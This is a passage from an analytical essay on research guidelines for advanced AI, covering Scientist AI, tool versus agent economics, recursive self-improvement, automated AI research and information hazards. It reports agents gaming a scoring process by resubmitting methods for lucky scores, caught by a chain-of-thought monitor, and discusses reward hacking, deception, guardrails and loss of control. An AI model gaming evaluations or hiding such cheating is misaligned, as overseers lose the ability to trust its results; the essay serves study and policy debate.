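Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed building AI that is intelligent and general but not autonomous. They argued that both of the main ways to train AI can produce unwanted goals. A system that learns from rewards may try to take control of them. It may also try to preserve itself and gain power, since both help with almost any goal. A system that learns by imitating people may pick up human drives, such as self-preservation, and learn to deceive as people do. Their alternative, Scientist AI, would explain and predict the world without trying to change it.

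The 2025 design has two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the data, with a probability for each. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging over the theories:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

Suppose an agent is about to install a software update on a hospital's computers. One theory of how the computers work, with a probability of 70 per cent, implies a 1 per cent chance of serious harm. Another, with a probability of 30 per cent, implies a 20 per cent chance. The average chance of harm, weighted by the probability of each theory, is 6.7 per cent. If the hospital blocks anything above 5 per cent, Scientist AI would stop the update, while a system that used only the more probable theory would allow it.

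A neural network would learn to approximate these probabilities. Bengio and colleagues wanted a training objective that has a single best solution and does not depend on the system's interactions with the world. More computing power should then bring the network closer to the right probabilities, whereas they expected it to make agents more dangerous. They also suggested asking the system for predictions about an imaginary world in which it does not exist or has no influence. Otherwise, a published election forecast could change how people vote and so help bring about the predicted result.

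The system's designers foresaw three uses: helping scientists, checking the actions that agents propose, and researching how to build smarter AI safely. They acknowledged that someone could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it how to reach a goal, carrying out the answer and feeding back the result. The design therefore protects against goals that arise by accident during training, but not against people who want to make it an agent.

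Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, described a later version that works in three stages:

1. Contextualise the data. Software converts documents into statements that are either true or false. If an article claims that a drug is safe, the software records that its author made the claim on a certain date. Only direct measurements, completed computations and proofs go in as facts. The system can then learn that people beg, boast and lie without learning to do the same.
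2. Predict. A network called the Predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true, given other statements. For harder questions, a component called the Explainer suggests intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof, and the Predictor averages over them.
3. Deploy. Ordinary code, called the scaffold, decides whether to release an answer. It asks the Predictor how likely particular harms would be if it released the answer and if it withheld it.

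The scaffold withholds the answer when the difference in log-odds exceeds a limit, α:

ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) > α

Here p₁ is the probability of harm if the scaffold releases the answer, and p₀ is the probability if it doesn't. With α set at 0.5, the scaffold would withhold an answer that raised the risk from 1 to 2 per cent, because the log-odds rise by about 0.7. But it would release one that raised the risk from 50 to 60 per cent, because the log-odds rise by only 0.4. Anyone who used this rule would probably also want a limit on the risk itself.

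The main training rule is never to reward the Predictor for what happens after people use its answers. This rules out human feedback, which rewards a model for its effect on the people who judge it, and choosing between versions of the Predictor by how well they did in use.

Bengio and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. To get a harmful plan past the scaffold, the Predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in the training pushes it to do so. Suppose, for example, that a disaster requires ten underestimates, each with a 10 per cent chance of happening by accident. The chance of all ten is 1 in 10 billion if they are independent, but it could be close to 10 per cent if they have a common cause, such as a gap in the data. The proof does not cover deliberate misuse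 or errors caused by too little data or computing power.

Neither paper tests a complete Scientist AI. The 2025 paper is a research plan, and the 2026 paper is a mathematical argument that sets out requirements for the first stage but no finished algorithm. It is therefore unknown whether such a system could predict as well as the language models companies already sell, or how much more it would cost.

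Other researchers have begun to work out how Scientist AI would fit into larger systems. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) deals with forecasts that influence what they predict. A forecast that a bank will fail may cause a run on the bank, while a reassuring forecast may prevent one, so either could turn out to be accurate. The Predictor can predict what would follow from each forecast, but the scaffold still has to choose which one to publish. Bengio and colleagues want such choices to follow written criteria that outsiders can audit. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one component of a larger system that also needs independent verification and operational controls. The Singapore consensus lists it as a possible guardrail for agents. A working guardrail could make agents safer, but it would also make companies more willing to deploy them.

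### A different goal for the field

All these proposals depend on a shared idea of what generality and intelligence are. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, doubted that one exists. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, but according to press reports, the company agreed with Microsoft that AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. The paper's main objection to AGI as the field's unifying goal was that it leads to poor science and badly chosen aims.

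Blili-Hamelin and colleagues named six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. It creates a false impression that researchers agree, encourages vague experiments, and presents political choices as technical ones. It also lets luck and money determine the field's goals, and it excludes affected communities and other disciplines. The sixth trap, which they called generality debt, is relying on a tool's flexibility to put off decisions about what it is for. A team building a general medical assistant can postpone deciding which patients it will serve and how many errors are acceptable, but someone must decide before a doctor can safely use it.

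They recommended that researchers state specific goals, pursue many goals by many methods, and include more people in choosing them. They couldn't rule out that a better definition of AGI would solve the problem, but they thought that a single grand goal conflicted with having many specific ones, and that the term would keep attracting hype however carefully researchers defined it.

Software can have a specific goal and still be dangerous, as when it is built to attack power grids. The criticism also applies to Aguirre's advice, because Blili-Hamelin and colleagues found eight meanings of generality in machine learning, including the variety of a system's tasks and its ability to handle unfamiliar data. Anyone who writes a guideline recommending less general systems has to specify which meaning they intend.

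In *Steering Technological Progress*, the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz proposed favouring innovations that increase demand for workers over those that replace them. They argued that this does the most good where governments are bad at compensating people who lose out, and that redistributing income becomes the better policy once technology has made most human labour nearly worthless.

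If AI does five of the ten equal tasks in a job, a worker can do the job twice as fast, and if it does nine, ten times as fast. If it does all ten, the employer no longer needs the worker. Aguirre cites modelling by Korinek and others in which automation raises wages at first but makes them collapse once it goes too far. Checking and correcting an AI system's work are often the last tasks left to people, so reducing autonomy also protects jobs. But tools that complement workers aren't necessarily safe, since one that makes a virologist ten times as productive could be very dangerous if misused.

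### Why tools turn into agents

Competition may lead developers to ignore all this advice. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern Branwen argued that agents, which pursue a goal through many actions with little human direction, will outcompete tools. Agents don't have to wait for a person to approve each step, and they can become more intelligent than passive systems because they can choose which data to collect and which calculations to run. Even a developer who only wants a better tool therefore has a reason to train it in some of the same ways as an agent.

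Human approval can be very slow. Suppose a task takes 50 actions of 10 seconds each, and a person needs 2 minutes to check an action. The task takes about 8 minutes without checks and 108 minutes if a person checks every action. If a reliable guardrail could pick out the riskiest tenth for a person to check, the task would take about 18 minutes. Many customers might accept that delay, which is a commercial argument for developing something like Scientist AI.

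Developments since Aguirre wrote have mostly supported Gwern's economic argument. In March 2025, Aguirre described general AI as still mostly tool-like, largely because it was not yet competent enough for people to trust it with complex actions. The Singapore consensus reports that the use of agents rose sharply during 2025 and that agents became more autonomous. Early in 2026, OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and its derivatives became the fastest-growing open-source projects in history. Programming assistants such as Anthropic's Claude have also become more autonomous.

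Some evidence also supports the argument about intelligence. Companies used rewards to train reasoning models to work through problems in steps, which means choosing what to think about next. On a test of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o scored 56 per cent, while OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 scored 78 and 88 per cent. These models could still be passive in use, but their training resembled an agent's. Bengio and colleagues rule out rewards that could teach a system to prefer certain future states of the world, so their design may be unable to use some of the methods behind these gains.

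However, rapid growth does not show that agents have displaced tools. The participants in Singapore also found that doubts about reliability and security were holding back adoption. The same model is often more likely to carry out harmful requests as an agent than as a chatbot. Agents' advantage over tools is probably largest in work such as programming, where people can test the result and undo mistakes, and smaller where an error could kill someone. The spread of agents is strong evidence of what companies build when nobody holds them responsible for the risks, but weaker evidence of what they would build under different rules.

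### Making tools pay

One reply to Gwern is that people can get most of what they want from AI without agents. The Future of Life Institute claims that tools designed for particular problems could deliver almost all the benefits people want from AGI, including better cancer diagnosis and millions of lives saved on the roads each year, but it gives no estimate to support "almost all". AlphaFold is better evidence, because it took about one hundred-thousandth of the computing needed to train GPT-4 and contributed to a Nobel prize. Aguirre argues that nuclear physicists need better tools more than they need an artificial colleague.

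A system can be too narrow for its task. Aguirre noted that self-driving cars need extensive knowledge of the world to be reliable enough for public roads, even though driving looks like a narrow task. A narrow system works best when people can state the problem precisely and provide good data, as they could for protein shapes. Aguirre also admitted that cures for many diseases would take longer without AGI, which he considered a real drawback. He would accept the delay because people can still build AGI later if they find a safe way, but may be unable to recover from building it badly.

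Governments could also use liability law to change which systems are profitable. Aguirre would make everyone responsible for a system in the overlap strictly liable for any harm it caused, so victims would not have to prove fault. Grossly negligent executives would be personally liable. A company could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive, small or demonstrably safe.

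Suppose an agent would earn a company $100 million a year more than a tool, but would cause $300 million more in harm. If victims can prove fault in only a fifth of cases, the company expects to pay an extra $60 million and builds the agent. Under strict liability it expects to pay the whole $300 million, so it builds the tool.

Liability works less well for catastrophes, because a company can't pay more than it owns. If a company worth $500 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of doing $50 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $50 billion a year, but the company's own expected loss is only $0.5 billion a year. Aguirre concluded that liability is ultimately the wrong way to prevent large-scale risks, but he valued it because legislators could introduce it quickly while they prepared licensing and other regulation.

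A simpler option is for public buyers to favour less autonomous systems. A health service, for example, could refuse to buy diagnostic software that acts without a doctor's approval, which would create a market for less autonomous tools without banning anything. This would matter most in medicine, education and defence, where the state is a large customer. It would have little effect on the programming tools that private companies buy, where agents are spreading fastest.

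### Can a researcher tell whether a project complies?

A researcher can't follow a recommendation without being able to tell which projects it covers. These vary a great deal:

| Recommendation | What a researcher would have to check | Is it precise enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Train with less than 10²⁷ FLOP | The total computing used, including for any model that supplied training data | Yes |
| Never reward a system for what follows from its answers | The sources of the rewards, and how the team chooses between versions | Mostly |
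| Filter dangerous knowledge out of training data | Whether the data passed an agreed filter | Once someone agrees on the filter |
| Build systems below expert level | How the system compares with experts at its intended tasks | If the guideline names a test |
| Build narrow systems | Whether the system has a short, fixed list of tasks | Only in clear cases |
| Build passive systems | What the system could do after someone modified it | No |
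| Complement workers | How employers will use the system | No |
| Stop treating AGI as the field's goal | The project's stated purpose | No |

The computing limit is the clearest rule but the least informative about danger, because better methods let developers do more with the same number of operations. The rule about rewards is more useful because a team can check its own training code to see whether the reward depends on clicks, sales or users' approval. Rewards such as marks for a correct proof are harder to classify, because they depend on the system's output but not on any effect outside the training process.

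The scores for autonomy, generality and intelligence are less precise than they look. The Future of Life Institute lists MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays board and video games, as an example of both strong generality and strong intelligence. That gives MuZero at least two points and puts it under rules at least as strict as those for o3, although hardly anyone would consider it as dangerous as o3.

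Passivity is harder still to judge. Aguirre's definition requires a system to have very little ability to act "even under modest modification", which is sensible because a harmless chatbot can become an agent when someone connects it to a browser and other programs. But researchers can't know what modifications other people will make, and almost any capable language model might fail the test. A guideline could solve this by specifying the modification. For example, a model could count as passive if it completes fewer than 5 per cent of a published set of 20-step tasks after an engineer has spent a day connecting it to a standard set of tools. The numbers would be open to argument, but a research team could run the test before deciding whether to continue.

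## Recommendations on AI that does AI research

An agent that does AI research can speed up every line of research a guideline covers, because researchers on any of them can use it, whereas an agent that books travel or drafts contracts changes only one kind of work. Suppose a field has ten lines of research that each produce one unit of progress a year. Abandoning one line would cut the field's output from 10 units to 9, while research agents that double everyone's speed would raise it to 20. Advice against building such agents is therefore a form of steering, since it concerns a single line, but it also works as pacing, since the other lines progress more slowly than they would with the agents.

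MacAskill wanted to restrict AI that automates AI research before any other capability because of how much it could speed up progress. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expected AI that can replace human researchers to compress decades of progress into years or months. That progress would include medical advances that greatly extend healthy life, so steering away from this line of research would also sacrifice unusually large benefits.

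The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. This process is now called recursive self-improvement. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, found that some writers apply the term to any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for fully autonomous improvement or for growth that keeps speeding up. A ban would cover the coding assistants that AI companies already use every day under the loosest definition, but no known system under the strictest.

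### When the loop sustains itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoided the term and asked when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in staff or computing power, which they called self-sustaining acceleration. In their model, better algorithms produce more capable models from the same computing power, and more capable models help to find better algorithms. Diminishing returns work against this loop, because researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first.

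The condition for self-sustaining acceleration is:

a + b × c > 1

Each letter is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent. Here a is the effect of existing algorithmic efficiency on the pace of new improvements, b is the effect of AI capabilities on that pace, and c is the effect of algorithmic efficiency on capabilities. Suppose a is 0.4, b is 0.5 and c is 1, so that a + bc is 0.9. Algorithms that are 10 per cent better then raise the pace of improvement by only about 9 per cent, so growth gradually slows. If b rises to 0.7, the total is 1.1 and growth speeds up.

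To compare this with data, Cunningham and colleagues rearranged the condition:

return to research × research gain per unit of capability × capability gain from better algorithms > 1

They put the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and estimated the last term at 6.5. On that estimate, tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points to the index. The loop would then sustain itself if each extra point made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive (1/6.5 ≈ 0.154).

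The actual gain seems to be smaller. Anthropic's staff estimated that its Mythos Preview model made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues spread this over a 16-point rise in the index since early 2025, which gives about 9 per cent per point. They thought the fourfold figure was very likely too high, but also that the gain per point was increasing.

This conclusion depends heavily on the return to research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. At 1.9, the gain needed per point would fall to about 8 per cent, slightly less than the 9 per cent above. The comparison is rough because the estimates measure research effort in different ways. The estimates are also very uncertain, and for two of the three areas the plausible range extends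 well below 1.

Chan and colleagues also calculated what might happen if AI did all AI research. OpenAI can generate around 10 trillion tokens a day, and a day of a researcher's work takes about half a million tokens. If expert-level systems cost no more to run than current ones, OpenAI's computers could do the work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. Under the average of the three estimates, the first doubling of software efficiency would take 4.5 months, and each later doubling would take 76 per cent as long as the one before. After about a year and a half, progress would be ten times as fast as now.

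The calculation leaves out limits on data and on computing power for experiments, and large training runs can take three months or more. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord argued that the time each loop takes is crucial, and that runaway growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. Tasks that AI can't speed up also limit progress more as the rest get faster. If two steps each use half of the computing power and AI reduces one step's use to zero, overall efficiency only doubles. Anthropic has already run into this problem, with human review becoming the bottleneck as Claude wrote more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

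Nobody should count on seeing the acceleration in time to respond. Another mathematical model, in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), implies that the loop can become self-amplifying before progress visibly speeds up, and that progress can also be rapid without self-amplification. A guideline that advised researchers to stop once they noticed an acceleration might therefore take effect too late.

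### What the companies report

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks which would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. The company wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Even the intern needed human intervention in more than half of its successful tasks of four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026).

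OpenAI's researchers are certainly using agents more. An OpenAI chart, reproduced on the blog of software developer Willison (2026), shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. The chart does not show how much the agents contributed.

Claude led about 1 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development early in 2026 and 26 per cent in August, with people supervising at a high level, according to the company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026). But these figures come from ratings by Anthropic's own models. Anthropic also compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers, and Mythos Preview's were better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025.

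Anthropic said these gains had not doubled the overall speed of its progress, and estimated that doubling it would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this estimate and guesses that progress would double if staff worked about five times as fast. If so, a real fourfold gain would have nearly doubled progress, so either the staff overestimated their productivity or the company underestimated its effect.

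Companies have reasons both to overstate and to understate such figures, since fast automation impresses investors but alarms regulators. Independent tests are rare. METR studied a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People needed about 16 hours of work, worth about $2,500, for each 1 per cent of extra speed. The Decoder reported that six AI models, each allowed to spend up to $10,000, made only small contributions. The test was hard because the models started from a version that people had already improved many times. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, concludes that outsiders depend almost entirely on patchy information that companies choose to release.

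### Limits on autonomy and limits on speed

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Bengio, met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety and proposed several red lines for AI. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. This rule would keep people involved in each new generation of AI. Anthropic has warned that if AI systems built their successors, rare cases of misalignment could compound and become harder to understand until people lost control.

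But requiring approval does little to limit speed. A company could approve every new model within a day and still have self-sustaining acceleration, because that depends on how much AI contributes to research, not on who gives permission. MacAskill's proposal to limit the capability itself would address speed more directly, but would cost the industry more.

Chan and colleagues published the most detailed recommendations in September 2026. Their co-authors include Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, Bengio, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. They addressed governments, not individual researchers, and set three priorities:

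- Find out what is happening. Companies might have to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their algorithms improve, and how people oversee the work. Outside experts could test systems before companies use them internally, or work inside the companies as inspectors do at American nuclear plants.
- Steer and constrain the process. Governments could require safety measures before automation expands, or limit how far capabilities may rise in a given period. They could also prepare to pause particular research workloads in data centres, and use prizes, tax incentives and computing power to support safety research and neglected medical treatments.
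- Prepare society to adapt, for example with emergency plans and better defences against biological attacks.

OpenAI and Anthropic are both trying to automate AI research, and Chan and colleagues didn't ask companies to stop. They warned that a government with the power to slow research could abuse it by exempting a favoured company. They also insisted that governments prepare before an intelligence explosion, since progress during one would outpace ordinary policymaking.

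A voluntary guideline can also be too slow. OpenAI took five months to publish its first tests after the 2025 recommendation on readable reasoning. If AI progress were ten times as fast, that delay would span more than four years of progress at the present rate. This is the best argument for halting work on AI that does AI research early, before the cycle of AI improving AI sustains itself. Pachocki expects AI companies to slow down voluntarily, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges 'Extreme Caution' With Pace of AI* (2026). Anthropic doubts that pausing alone would help but would like the world to have a verifiable way to slow or pause frontier development.

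Researchers can at least help to measure the loop. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes tracking research automation and its bottlenecks as a relatively modest measure that might help people steer AI progress. Cunningham and colleagues proposed experiments that give research teams different amounts of labour and computing power. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

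### Automating safety research

The main argument for continuing is that the same agents could speed up safety research. Anthropic's researchers tested this by giving agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten problems to fix in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and vulnerability to jailbreaks (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*).

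Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read a survey of earlier research, chose a method and described it in a short paper. Another model checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying answers from a stronger AI. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one advanced chip, and a separate program scored the result. The agents could read one another's results but never saw the test questions.

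The score for each benchmark was the share of the gap to perfect performance that the method had closed:

gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

Chen and colleagues combined the scores on three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. A method that closed 80, 80 and 10 per cent of the gap on three benchmarks would score 40 per cent, compared with an ordinary average of 57. They rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or instruction following.

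The best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, with the lowest figure for sycophancy and the highest for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a goal instead of doing what the user wants). They also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had no information about, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the problems, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The contest was unequal because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while each team of agents submitted about 150 methods. Picking the best of so many noisy scores also exaggerates the agents' performance. If chance typically moved a score by 3 points, the best of 150 equally good methods would look about 8 points better than it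 was. But the agents cost only about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

In a further test, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its safety training. It closed 65 per cent of the gap in about 60 hours, using around 2,400 training examples. The released Opus 4.8 had closed 72 per cent. This is an encouraging sign that each generation of AI may be able to help align the next, but Sonnet 5 was only two points behind the early version on the Epoch index, and the test covered no problems beyond the original ten.

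The agents succeeded where researchers already had good benchmarks. Nobody has comparable tests for failures that are very rare or have not appeared yet, and it is harder to score how well people supervise AI that knows more than they do. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. They also warned that serious failures may appear only when agents work for days, so each experiment would take much longer. Alignment could then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

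Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most cases, agents had resubmitted the same method to try for a lucky score. A monitor caught them by reading their chains of thought, but Anthropic cautioned that future models might not reveal cheating so openly. Automated safety research therefore depends partly on models' reasoning being readable, and the reasoning of frontier models is becoming less so.

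### Can a guideline separate the two uses?

The benefit of separating them could be large. In the earlier invented example, a danger arrived after 5 years and protection against it after 10. Research agents would change those dates as follows:

| Effect of research agents | Danger arrives (years) | Protection arrives (years) | Years without protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Dangerous work 5 times as fast | 1 | 10 | 9 |
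| Dangerous work 5 times as fast, protective work 1.5 times | 1 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Both 5 times as fast | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Protective work 5 times as fast | 5 | 2 | 0 |

Speeding up both equally reduces the unprotected period from five years to one, but also leaves society only a year to prepare for the danger. We don't know which row is closest to reality. According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, existing data can't show whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety.

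A guideline can't separate safety research from capabilities research by telling researchers which skills to give an agent. An agent that can design training methods to make a model honest can also design methods to make it better at programming. Anthropic has publicly released the software from its experiment, and replacing the deception benchmarks with programming benchmarks would turn it into a tool for capabilities research. Successful safety research can also speed up AI development, because a model that no longer cheats on its tasks is a more useful research assistant. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made models less capable but not those that made them more capable.

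Separating safety uses from capabilities uses is more practical after a company has built the agent. The company could specify which scores its agents may try to improve, reserve part of their computing power for safety research, and let outside auditors inspect the records. An agent told to reduce deception leaves different records from one told to make training faster, even if both use the same model. Work that serves both safety and capabilities, such as reducing reward hacking, would still need to be judged case by case.

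Exempting small experiments would be simpler still. Training the small models for all 1,601 attempts took roughly 3 × 10²¹ FLOP at the chip speeds in MIRI's draft treaty, not counting the computing used by the agents themselves. That is less than a third of the treaty's threshold for inspecting a single training run. But small experiments can produce better algorithms for large models, and Chan and colleagues found mixed evidence on how well such results carry over to the frontier. If they carry over well, the exemption would leave open one of the main routes to a self-sustaining acceleration.

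## What a published guideline reveals to those who would ignore it

Advice against building AI that does AI research makes sense only if such AI would be powerful. Anyone who reads the advice learns this, and people who don't share the worry behind it can use a list of dangerous lines of research to find promising ones.

This warning reveals little, because OpenAI and Anthropic have both announced that they are automating their research. Naming a method that only a few university groups have tried would reveal much more.

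### Methods, ideas and attention

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) distinguishes six kinds of information hazard (a risk from spreading true information) by how the information is passed on. Three of them matter most here. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb, which may be all that a well-prepared developer needs. An attention hazard arises when someone highlights an especially potent idea, even if it is already public.

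Publishing an AI model's weights or training code could create a data hazard, and describing a new training method in one sentence could create an idea hazard. A guideline that names a line of research without explaining how to pursue it mainly creates an attention hazard.

Bostrom's other three types are easier to overlook. People may copy a bad example (a template hazard), a vivid description may cause harmful states of mind (an evocation hazard), and a statement may reveal something about the person who makes it (a signalling hazard). He noted that serious academics may avoid a topic that attracts cranks, for fear of looking like cranks. For the same reason, able researchers might refuse to sign a guideline that reads like science fiction.

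Drawing attention to public information can be dangerous because an adversary has many ways to do harm and must find out which would work best. Suppose 5 of 200 possible lines of research are very powerful, and a company has the money to pursue 10 but doesn't know which are the powerful ones. It would pick an average of 0.25 of them if it chose at random from all 200, and 2.5 if it chose at random from a published list of 20 that includes all 5. These numbers are invented, and an expert would gain less from the list because they would already choose better than chance.

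In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, wrote to a colleague that the group had become aware of biological and chemical weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them by repeatedly expressing concerns". The group started a weapons programme the following month, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida’s Anthrax Program*. The article suggests that he may have been thinking of the US defense secretary, William Cohen, who had held up a bag of sugar on television in 1997 and said that the same amount of anthrax could kill half of Washington.

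George Tenet, a former head of the CIA, said instead that al-Qaeda became interested after a Japanese cult's 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway. The warnings also didn't make the weapons easier to produce. The programme began with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000, its first scientist failed to obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax, and the group had to abandon its laboratory after the American-led invasion in 2001. Attention gave al-Qaeda a goal it lacked the means to reach, but an AI company that reads a guideline may already have the means.

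A guideline can also prevent information hazards. If researchers drop a dangerous line of research early, nobody will write the papers that explain how to make it work. Naming that research creates an attention hazard to avoid idea and data hazards, which is worthwhile if enough people follow the advice.

### Leavers and newcomers

Here is an example with invented numbers. A guideline names a dangerous line of research, and 30 researchers leave it. Companies replace half of them, and 10 newcomers join because the guideline made the line sound powerful. The line therefore loses 5 researchers overall. If companies replace all 30 leavers, it gains 10. The general formula is:

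net change = newcomers − leavers × (1 − share of leavers replaced)

With 30 leavers and 10 newcomers, the guideline shrinks the line only if companies replace fewer than two-thirds of the people who leave.

The line may also become more reckless as it shrinks. Suppose it began with 100 researchers, 40 of whom took its dangers seriously. Thirty of those 40 leave, and 25 people who don't share their concerns join. The line now has 95 researchers, only 10 of whom take the dangers seriously. They may be too few to win an argument about whether to run a risky experiment.

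However, if all 30 leavers move to protective work, the guideline may be worthwhile even if the dangerous line gains 10 people. The number of newcomers is the hardest of these figures to estimate, because people rarely say that a warning attracted them, as al-Zawahiri did in his message.

### When publication helps defenders more than attackers

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out how to judge whether publishing research helps people who would misuse it more than it helps people who would prevent the misuse. Attackers gain little from a publication if they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, or if they couldn't apply it. The people who gain most are skilled enough to use a discovery but not to make it, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe called the "Goldilocks zone".

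The leading companies would probably learn little from a guideline on frontier AI, since they already know which lines of research look promising. Hobbyists could do little with it because they can't afford large training runs. The readers who would gain most are in between, such as a wealthy government or a new company deciding where to invest.

How much defenders gain from publication depends on whether they already knew of the danger, whether a remedy exists, and how much the remedy costs. Publishing flaws in ordinary software tends to help them because programmers can often write a fix within weeks and send it to users automatically. Security researchers therefore usually publish a flaw after giving the software's maker time to repair it. Publication helps less with locks. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from any of its ordinary keys. The only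 complete remedy was to give up the master-key system, which meant changing locks by hand in buildings around the world.

Shevlane and Dafoe thought that misuse of AI often resembles the problem with the locks, because it exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals had used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. People recognise one another by voice, and no software update can change that. Software that detects AI-generated material helps less than it might seem to. Researchers at the University of Washington built a system called Grover to write fake news for study. When they used a detector to filter its output, the remaining articles were harder to detect.

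"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" tentatively concludes that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. That is not enough to justify secrecy, because the paper's framework deliberately leaves out benefits of publishing such as economic growth and public scrutiny of AI companies. The framework also focuses on people who intend harm, while most people who ignored a guideline would do so because they thought the risk was exaggerated. An appendix extends the reasoning to careless users, who are more like this group.

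Shevlane and Dafoe also rejected a common excuse for publishing, that another group will soon release the same result. They argued that researchers should instead ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. They recommended judging the family of methods a paper belongs to, because a weakness in one model may disappear in the next. In 2019, for example, some people thought OpenAI's language model GPT-2 was too hard to direct to be useful for propaganda, but later models soon began to solve that problem.

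A guideline can help defenders by warning people who would otherwise do something dangerous without realising it. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) describe such a case in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*. In 2001, Australian scientists who wanted to control mouse populations added a gene to the mousepox virus and found that the modified virus killed vaccinated mice. Critics feared that the result showed how to make smallpox resistant to vaccines. The Australian government thought publication was safer, largely because another group might add a similar gene to a contagious virus without considering what it could do.

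Lewis and colleagues also explain why the number and skill of potential misusers matter. If only a few sophisticated groups could do harm, publishing an easy discovery reveals little, because those groups probably know it already. If many unskilled people could do harm, publishing even an easy discovery may tell most of them something they would never have found themselves. Guideline writers can therefore be fairly open about research that requires a huge training run, but they should be more careful about research that needs only a few chips.

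Steering works best before anyone has invested heavily in a line of research, but naming a line while it is still obscure also reveals the most to those who would ignore the guideline. Guideline writers have to decide whether an early warning is worth the attention it draws to the research, as biologists did when they warned publicly against mirror bacteria (hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules). The case for naming an obscure line is strongest when researchers are likely to reach it soon without noticing the danger.

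### Rules for sharing results

Safety researchers face similar questions whenever they discover something that could also make AI more capable. Some of them want a shared policy on which results to publish and what to do with the rest. AI safety organisations may have internal rules, but unless they compare those rules, the most permissive organisation effectively decides for everyone what gets published.

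A useful policy would rate each result by how practical and original it is, and by how much it helps supply something that powerful AI still lacks. The people applying it would therefore need a description of what is missing, which could be the most hazardous document of all. Keeping that description secret would make the policy much harder for other researchers to debate or adopt.

Others reply that the wider machine-learning field has to help write the rules, because researchers become defensive when outsiders try to regulate their work. Advocates of a private policy answer that most of the field doesn't share their view of the risks, and that capabilities researchers are the people they want to withhold results from. Both sides have a point, because they have different rules in mind. A small group can decide alone what to do with its own discoveries, but it can't write a research guideline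 alone, because the researchers it hopes to steer have to read and accept it.

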